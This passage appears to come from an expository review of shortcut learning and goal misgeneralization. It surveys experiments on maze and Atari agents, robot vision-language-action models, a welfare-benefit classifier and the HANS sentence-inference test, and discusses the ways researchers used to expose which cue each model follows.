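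Object size is a likelier reason than network type for the difference between Brown and Young's results and those of Langosco and colleagues. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to their convolutional network, but Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks. Each square of Brown and Young's maze takes up 16 × 16 pixels in the agent's view, whereas an object in the original test with the yellow gem might be a single pixel, so shape was more available in the larger pictures.

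Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit a ranking by giving every object a score, like a chess rating. In this model, the probability that an agent chooses one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So each agent had a fairly consistent order of preference among objects, although nothing in its training required one. The preferences are graded, so they resemble a weighted sum more than a strict ranking.

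The order also depended on what the agent had learned earlier. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed target. In the simplest version, colour and shape are equally easy to learn, so each gets half of the increase.

Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and the first goal is a red cross. Red and cross each rise to 0.5. If the second goal is a red ring, its value starts at 0.5 because of its colour, so training adds only the remaining 0.5. Red rises to 0.75 and ring to 0.25, while cross stays at 0.5. The agent now values a cross more than a ring, although its latest training was on rings. With the stages reversed, ring ends at 0.5 and cross at 0.25.

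The agents showed the same effects. Values from the first stage persisted, and a repeated cue gained strength and limited how much the cue introduced in the second stage could gain. The full model also allows for cues that the agent learns faster or confuses with one another. It predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one training seed per agent. Given the results from the 5 × 5 maze, the ranking of any single agent deserves little trust, though averages over many agents are more reliable.

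### Cheese or corner, depending on the distance

A learned preference need not be a fixed ordering. In another maze game by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse searches for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within larger regions around the corner. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese in other parts of the maze, but it continued to use location until the region was quite large.

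*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, which had been trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner, whereas an agent that strictly ranked one above the other would have made the same choice every time.

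Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese using three distances: the number of steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent reaches the cheese. Using the distances removes more than a third of the errors but leaves many choices unexplained.

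Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. It would not affect a planner that only minimised steps, so they suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. But the three distances are correlated, so a regression can separate their effects only roughly.

Mini and colleagues call the agent's goals context-dependent. A weighted sum could also produce this pattern if cheese counts for more when it is close, just as a strong colour counts for more than a pale one. Either way, the ranking a tester finds depends on how far away the cheese is in the test mazes.

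The researchers also looked inside the network and found, about halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal values) whose activity marks the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze lay somewhere else, and in 11% when it lay in the same place. This counterfactual test changes the network's internal state instead of its input, and it indicates that these channels affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese. Changing just one of the 32,768 values at that layer often sent the agent towards a place the researchers had picked, although this did not work for every place.

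The agent's training may explain why it kept both goals. When the cheese is always in the corner square, the agent can earn the full reward by going there, without recognising cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, going to the corner brings the agent close, but it still has to find the cheese, so both cues are useful.

### Looking for the levels where the agent fails

Random coins in 2% of levels were enough in CoinRun, but the designers knew which levels to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a training method that looks for such levels by itself. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best reward that any policy could expect on a level and the reward that the agent's policy can expect:

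G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected reward. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises the policy's regret on the mix of levels where that regret is highest.

A high average reward can hide a shortcut. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the shortcut and the intended goal conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always follows the shortcut does as well as possible on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each conflicting level, so its average is at most α below the best possible. Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at one that follows the shortcut. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that this can happen.

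Training for minimax regret rules it out in principle. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy trained to within ε of that optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including any mix used after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games. In their version of Keys and Chests, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and conflicting levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training misgeneralized in this game, and in a game with cheese in a corner, until about 10% of the training levels were conflicting. In the third game, where the cheese usually lies on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

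The regret-based methods store the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible reward, and train on those more often. In the corner game, agents trained with any of them went to the cheese when only 1% of the levels were conflicting. The most advanced method also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best reward for each level, it worked in all three games at every nonzero share of conflicting levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

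The best possible reward is usually unknown, so the program estimates it from the highest reward the agent has achieved on that level. In Keys and Chests this failed, and the advanced method did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests among ten keys, an agent rarely scores well by luck. The program then underestimates the best possible reward, calculates a low regret, and skips the levels that would have corrected the agent.

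The method also needs a source of conflicting levels and a reward that is correct on them. When the training mix had no such levels, the method succeeded only if it could create them by changing stored levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

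## Agents that follow a stand-in: Pong, other Atari games and robots

Ordinary games can contain competing cues by accident, unlike the mazes and platform games above, where researchers set them up deliberately. In Pong, an agent can play almost perfectly while inferring the ball's height from another object that moves with it.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple version of table tennis with a ball and two paddles that move up and down. A player scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so results range from −21 to 21. The intended rule is to move the paddle to where the ball will arrive.

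In Pong, the computer opponent is programmed to move its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually near the ball's height, and an agent can use either one to decide where to move its own paddle. The opponent's paddle is larger than the ball, which may make it the more available cue.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle. The agents could no longer catch the ball when the researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. HackAtari is a set of tools for making such changes in Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so the tools change the numbers that a game keeps in memory while it runs.

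In Pong, two memory cells, 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Cell 21 controls the paddle, while the game overwrites any new value in cell 50 at the next step. At every step, the tool compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is heading for the agent, the tool resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it hit the ball, so the paddle stands still. After the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again. The ball behaves as before, but the paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

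Agents trained on ordinary Pong with PPO, the method used to train the CoinRun agents, averaged 16.0 on that game and −12.6 when the opponent didn't move. Random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the motionless opponent from the start reached 18.1, so PPO can learn to play without a moving opponent.

The drop shows that the agents needed the opponent's movement, but it doesn't show exactly how they used it. An agent that copied the height of the opponent's paddle would go to the wrong place in a predictable way, but the score alone can't confirm this copying. Recording where the agent's paddle went each time the ball approached would test for it more directly.

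*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, repeated the Pong test with six training methods. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, and four of the others also ended between −13 and −18. The exception was IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Its agents scored only 9 in ordinary Pong, but still 6 against the motionless opponent. Training on Pong therefore often, but not always, produces agents that rank the paddle above the ball. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA that might explain its robustness, but did not test them separately.

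The form of the input may also matter. One PPO agent received masks marking the positions of objects instead of the ordinary picture, and its score fell only from 19 to 12. The masks still include the opponent's paddle, so the agent could have relied on it. The agent also trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the masks may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

### Why a map of important pixels misses the shortcut

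An importance map colours the parts of a picture by how strongly they affect a network's output. People often use these maps to check whether a network relies on the right things. In Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays as intended. Such an agent needs the ball and its own paddle to make a return, and the opponent's paddle to aim.

The map shows which objects matter, but not how the agent uses them. Suppose one agent moves to the height of the ball and uses the opponent's paddle only for aiming, while another moves to the height of the opponent's paddle and uses the ball only to judge when it will arrive. Both agents depend on the ball and both paddles, so their maps could look alike. They behave differently only when the opponent's paddle is not level with the ball.

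Researchers learned what drove the cheese-seeking mouse's choices by replacing activity inside its network, so Blüml and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that changing the game is the only way to expose such a shortcut explicitly. In both cases, though, the researchers had to change the value of one cue and observe what the agent did.

### Why the test games should be easier

An agent may do worse in a changed game because it relied on something the change removed, or because the game became harder. Earlier tests often made games more complex, so either explanation could account for a drop in performance. Blüml and colleagues instead look for changes that leave a game equally hard, or make it easier, for a player who follows the intended rule. If a skilled agent then fails, added difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

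In Freeway, for example, the player guides a chicken across a road, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. One variation stops all the cars. In Space Invaders, shields protect the player, and one variation moves the shields three pixels to the right, which people may not notice.

The 2024 version of HackAtari offered 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 it offered more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 of these variations, covering 17 games, though their paper's main text gives the number as 30 at one point. None of the agents had trained on the variations.

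To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. The final analysis includes 128 of the 160 participants. Average scores were higher in the variation for 13 of the 15 games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

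The table gives average scores in the original game and in the variation for people and for three of the training methods.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
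| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, performed much worse after a three-pixel shift that hardly affected PPO. The variations did not always lower scores. In Star Gunner, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

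To compare players, Blüml and colleagues calculate the change in score relative to random play:

PC = [(M_mod − R_mod) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|

M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts refer to the modified and original games. In Pong, R is about −20.6 in both versions. PPO scored 38.6 points above random play in the original and 5.6 in the variation, a change of −85%. IMPALA's change was −10%. People improved from 5.4 points above random play to 8.4, a change of +55%.

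These percentages measure how each player copes with the change and are a poor guide to who plays better. In the changed game, people scored −12 and PPO scored −15, so the agent fell roughly to the level of a beginner.

In the comparison with agents, people's improvement may partly be due to learning, because everyone played the variation last, after extra practice. Blüml and colleagues also chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results can't show how often agents fail in simplified games generally. But neither practice nor selection explains why a DQN agent that crossed the road 27 times in traffic never crossed it when the cars had stopped.

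### Agents that receive a list of objects

Some agents in the study receive information about objects, such as their positions and sizes, instead of pixels. Changes of colour hardly affect these agents, because their input contains little or no colour information. The SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree over object properties, had the smallest drop in score. Their score across the tested games fell by 20%, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is expert human play. It fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games used in the human study.

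The 20% figure applies only to SCoBots. Other object-based agents lost more, and most changes to gameplay rather than appearance hurt all of these agents. Even an agent that receives the exact positions of the ball and both paddles can still follow the wrong object.

### When a low score is not a shortcut

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys and coconuts raised people's average score from 460 to 2,431 but lowered the PPO agent's from 13,525 to 0. The agent seems to have learned to fight monkeys but not to reach the joey.

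The 2024 experiments suggest a less dramatic explanation. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games and on the variations, in shorter runs, and compared three average scores:

| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
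| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, agents trained on the variation did about as well as agents in the original game. The variations were therefore learnable, and the drop in the middle column reflects what the agents had learned earlier. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, agents scored nothing even after training on the variation.

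Removing the enemies makes these two games easier for people, who can see where they are supposed to go. But an agent that starts by moving at random loses the early rewards it could learn from, and the remaining reward may be too far away to find by chance. An agent that scores zero in Kangaroo never learned to reach the joey, so its score isn't evidence that it learned a rule for reaching the joey and ranked another cue above that rule.

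Even when a variation is learnable, an agent's failure on it does not show which cue the agent follows. In Freeway, PPO failed among stopped cars but scored 39 when the cars stopped at the edge, which is better than in normal traffic. This counts against the explanation that it failed because it times its steps by the traffic. IMPALA did the reverse, scoring 35 among stopped cars and 11 when they stopped at the edge. The two methods must have learned different rules, and explaining either would take further variations that change one thing at a time. Pong is a clearer case because the researchers knew how the opponent moves and could disable one specific connection.

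### Robots that ignore the instruction

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Such a model is meant to follow the instruction wherever the objects are. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the model can learn to use the scene as a stand-in for the instruction.

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in tiny changes to where the objects start. A model can therefore score over 90% by repeating movements that worked in training.

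In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while changing one aspect of the task at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of them completed. The second row is a version of the first model without the robot's wrist camera. π0 is a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Model | Ordinary test | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved | Background changed |
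|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 80.0 |

The large drops in performance after a change of camera or starting pose are not enough to show that a robot learned a shortcut. The robot may still target the correct object but misjudge its distance from a new angle, which is a failure of skill.

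Rewording the instruction had the second-smallest average effect, a drop of 25 percentage points across the ten models. This could mean that the models understand different wordings, pick out a few keywords, or pay little attention to the words at all. Rewording can't distinguish these explanations, because the correct action stays the same.

Fei and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with a blank. On the LIBERO tasks that involve different objects, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. Its performance fell substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks.

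They then changed the instruction so that a different action was correct, for example by replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene containing several groceries. Success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. This is much stronger evidence than the blank instruction, because a robot that receives no instruction has little choice but to guess from the scene, whereas here the robot was told which object to pick up and still went for another.

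For these tasks, the models rank the scene above the instruction. The long tasks are an exception, so the order isn't the same everywhere.

### Reaching for an object that is not there

The scene contains several cues, including what an object looks like and where it usually stands. Fei and colleagues found that adding other objects hardly affected five of the models, but performance dropped sharply when the target was moved. They infer that the models had memorised positions. But a robot also has to move differently to reach a moved object, so it might fail even if it had recognised the object.

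Zhou and colleagues instructed a model to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then changed the scene and observed where the arm went. When they removed the bottle, the arm still closed its gripper at the usual place. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. When they moved the target slightly, the arm went towards the old position. These are examples rather than counts, but they show the model following the wrong rule, which a success rate cannot show.

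Zhou and colleagues also measured how far an object could move before the models failed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5, a successor of π0, still had some success up to about 0.4. When the researchers rearranged the objects in the part of LIBERO that tests different goals, π0.5 completed 38% of its attempts and the other two completed none. A more varied training set may explain some of π0.5's advantage, but its design also differs from that of the other models.

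The study is less clear about the effect of wording. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues call the models severely sensitive to slight rewording, but in their results they say the models appear stable when the instructions change. The experiments by Fei and colleagues are better evidence on this.

### Newer models on the same tests

Scores on the changed tasks have risen since 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completed 96.75% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, without extra training on the variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes another that completed 98.2% of the ordinary tasks and 87.8% of the variants, where it scored 2.1 points above π0.5. This model completed 96.2% of tasks when the arm started in a different pose, a change that had reduced π0's score to 6.6%. New camera angles and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult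 for it.

That model also completed 91.2% of the tasks with reworded instructions, but a robot that ignored the words could complete these too. The decisive test is still to give the robot an instruction for a different task in the same scene.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a 50-task benchmark of this kind. It keeps LIBERO's layouts, but its instructions call for feasible actions that rarely or never appeared with those layouts in training. Besides success, it records whether the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, which helps distinguish a lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal.

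### A camera angle that gives away the task

Models trained on far more data also rely on the scene in this way. Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three models trained on it to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of cola instead. Both tasks occur in the collection, but in recordings from different projects.

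Each project tends to have its own room, cameras and tasks. The look of a scene therefore indicates which project it resembles, and the project indicates the likely task. Xing and colleagues describe this with two variables: u for what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and v for what should not, such as the camera angle. They measure how much one reveals about the other by

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

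Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the data consist of two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera angles, and that u and v are independent within each part. The angle then reveals which part a recording comes from, and nothing more about the task, so I(u, v) is exactly 1 bit. Working out the entropies gives

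Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two parts.

More variety within each part makes the shortcut less useful without removing it. If each part has one task and one angle, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle determines the task. If each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. The angle still narrows eight tasks to four, but the robot needs the instruction to choose among them.

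Xing and colleagues also tested this on a real robot arm. They continued training π0 with one instruction always filmed from viewpoint A and another always filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot often carried out the first. It succeeded 20% of the time on these swapped combinations. Human judges gave its behaviour a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means no tendency to do the task associated with the viewpoint.

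Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%. The new recordings did not contain the swapped combinations from the test, but they showed that a viewpoint need not determine the task, which was enough in a setting with three objects. Generating artificial images of the original recordings from the other viewpoint also helped, giving a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success.

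The preference for viewpoint over instruction could therefore change, even in a model that had already learned from a large set of robot recordings. Xing and colleagues did not study how the cues rank in models trained on the full collection, so it is unclear whether those models respond mainly to the camera angle, the background or something else.

Greater variety in training data can also make shortcut learning worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small vision-language-action model then failed every test that combined a task with an unfamiliar viewpoint, because each viewpoint in its training data identified exactly one task.

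## Test sets that isolate one condition: a benefits rule and sentence inference

The rule for a welfare benefit is a short list of conditions, so a tester can build cases in which only one of them decides the answer. Bench-Capon tested neural networks this way in 1993, using a benefit he had invented. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated his experiment with modern networks, which failed in largely the same way.

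### Six conditions, two of them missed

The benefit covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A person is eligible only if all six conditions hold:

1. The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
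5. The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

Each case describes a person using 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant random numbers. Half of the people are eligible. To create an ineligible person, the program picks one condition for them to fail and fills in the facts unrelated to that condition at random.

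Steging and colleagues trained small networks on 2,400 such cases, as Bench-Capon had, and then on 50,000. They also built two test sets. In one, everyone meets conditions 2 to 6, so only age and sex decide the answer. In the other, everyone meets conditions 1 to 5, so only distance and type of patient decide it. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 50 runs.

| Hidden layers | Training cases | Ordinary test | Ineligible people fail exactly one condition | Only age and sex decide | Only distance and patient type decide |
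|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 98.9 | 72.6 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 98.9 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 99.8 | 82.9 | 64.5 | 64.2 |

With 2,400 training cases, the networks scored 50% on cases where only distance and patient type mattered. A network that accepts everyone gets that score, and Bench-Capon's networks did accept everyone on such cases. In the age test, accepting everyone would score 42.5%, so age had a small effect on the answers.

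### Why ordinary cases hide the gap

A person with randomly generated attributes usually fails several of the rule's conditions. In Bench-Capon's data, ineligible people failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, and four conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of all cases correctly.

The same arithmetic applies to the repeated experiment. A network that ignores age and distance would wrongly accept an ineligible person only if that person met the other four conditions. If every value is equally likely, the probability that a random person meets each condition is 6/32 for having paid enough contributions, 1/2 for being the spouse, 1/2 for being in the UK, and about 3/10 for having little enough capital, so 1.4% of people meet all four. Cases built to fail on age or distance make up a third of the ineligible cases, which are half of the total, so the network still gets 99.8% of all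 cases right.

A training set of 2,400 cases therefore contains only about six that such a network would get wrong. A set of 50,000 contains about 117, which may be why the larger set helped.

Condition 6 is also hard to find. Neither the distance nor the type of patient says anything about eligibility until the network combines them.

The networks trained on 2,400 cases scored 71% to 73% on the test where each ineligible person fails exactly one condition. A network that ignored only age and distance would score about 83%, so these networks must also have accepted many people who failed one of the other four conditions. A network that rejects people only when they fail several conditions would behave this way, and it would make few errors on ordinary training cases.

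### Training on people who fail only once

Bench-Capon changed the training data so that every ineligible person failed exactly one condition. When Steging and colleagues did the same with 2,400 cases, accuracy rose by roughly 30 percentage points on the two special tests and fell slightly on the ordinary test. With 50,000 cases, the networks scored around 99% on the ordinary test and 98% on people who failed exactly one condition. Their output also switched from "no" to "yes" at the correct ages, 60 and 65, whereas the output of Bench-Capon's retrained networks had switched at 45 and 50.

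The networks were able to learn the two missing conditions. When Steging and colleagues simplified the benefit to just these two conditions, with no irrelevant numbers, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on both special tests, even when trained on ordinary cases. Similarly, networks learned the symbols in the black-and-white images from 2019 perfectly once there was no simpler pattern to use.

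They found a comparable gap with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage, which involve ten yes/no facts and so 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. When the answer depended only on whether the act could be attributed to the person, they still scored 91% to 94%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%. Nearly all the errors were on cases where the answer was "no". Steging and colleagues report that the three-layer networks got 87.5% of these wrong, although the accuracy they give implies about 68%. Either figure suggests that the networks mostly ignored the condition.

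### Word overlap instead of meaning

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. A model answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". This task has no complete list of conditions, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote sentence templates for which the answer is clear. Their test is called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems).

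"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) proposes that models may treat words shared by two sentences as a sign that the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis. This shortcut works well in MNLI, a standard training collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, where 2,158 pairs support it and 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle these with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

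HANS tests three versions of the shortcut, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the table gives an example where it is wrong and the percentage accuracy of four models on such pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Shortcut: a premise implies | Premise → hypothesis that does not follow | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
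| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| any complete grammatical part of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

DA compares words without regard to their order, ESIM reads them in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical tree. BERT learned from a large amount of other text before it was trained on MNLI. The four models scored between 67% and 84% on the ordinary MNLI test, and between 93% and 100% on the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the right answer.

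HANS works like the special test sets for the benefits rule. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so word overlap is the same throughout, and the correct answer depends on the grammar and the meanings of words such as "if". A model that relies on overlap predicts "entailment" every time.

These models might also have failed because the sentences were too hard or too strange. McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the test requires. They also tested people recruited from an online work platform, who averaged 76% on HANS. A similar group averaged 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder. But the recruits did about equally well on HANS whether the right answer was "entailment" or not. Three linguists averaged 97%.

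BERT did not always follow the shortcut. It got no pairs right when the subject and object changed places, but it got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", and about half right when the hypothesis came from a clause after a word such as "if". An average over one type of shortcut therefore hides large differences between constructions.

### A new shortcut in place of the old one

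McCoy and colleagues then enlarged the training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS. BERT and ESIM now scored 100% on nearly every part of the test. DA can't use word order, so unsurprisingly it still got only 26% of the word-overlap pairs right when the hypothesis did not follow.

These scores could come from memorising the templates, so the researchers retrained the models with some templates left out. BERT's results on the omitted templates varied widely. On pairs such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" and "The lawyer saw the banker", its accuracy rose from 22% originally to 98% after training without that template, so it had learned something from the other examples.

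The extra training made BERT worse on passive sentences. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on pairs in which "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". The researchers had left this template out of the extra training data but kept passive examples in which the hypothesis does not follow. BERT had probably learned to reject any hypothesis that comes with a passive premise. Examples that break one shortcut can create another if they are too uniform.

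### Editing an example until its answer changes

Templates produce stiff sentences about doctors and lawyers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) instead paid online workers to edit real examples. For film reviews, workers had to change a negative review to a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The film, its genre and most of the wording stay the same. For sentence inference, workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other alone.

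Such an edit changes what the intended rule depends on, so a model that still gives its old answer must be relying on something the worker did not change. But the instruction to make "no unnecessary changes" still allows different edits. When two workers edited the same review, the words they marked for change overlapped by only about a quarter.

The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. Three other workers checked the label of each sentence pair. The score is accuracy, reported separately for original and edited texts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network, which reads a review word by word.

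| Training reviews | Tested on originals | Tested on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Edited | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The second row shows that edited examples are no better than originals when used alone. Workers have their own habits, which a network can learn. When the training data includes both originals and edits, a word that indicates the genre appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer helps the network predict the sentiment.

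Sentence inference shows the same effect more clearly. A network given only the hypothesis, without the premise needed to judge it, still classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, where guessing gives about a third. After training on hypotheses from the combined data, it did little better than guessing. Each hypothesis now appeared with several premises and several correct answers, so its wording did little to predict the answer.

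*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, by Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), uses edits only for testing. It proposes that the experts who built a dataset edit its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. One original sentence describes two similar chow dogs face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes it false. The experts must not look at a model's answers while editing, because that would tailor the test to one model's weaknesses. They can produce about 1,000 edited examples in a week.

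The edited versions of one example form a *contrast set*. Besides accuracy, Gardner and colleagues measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every member right. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of a four-member set right only 41% of the time, and a larger set even less often, so consistency is comparable only between sets of similar size.

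Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests across ten datasets, by as much as 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model uses a wrong rule, but a high score doesn't prove it uses the right one, since nobody can write every possible edit.

All these results are old. BERT was the strongest model in the HANS study, and we can't infer from its scores how the language models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. The test sets have also been public for years, so a high score today could partly reflect memorised examples.

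### Measuring a shortcut without knowing the right answers

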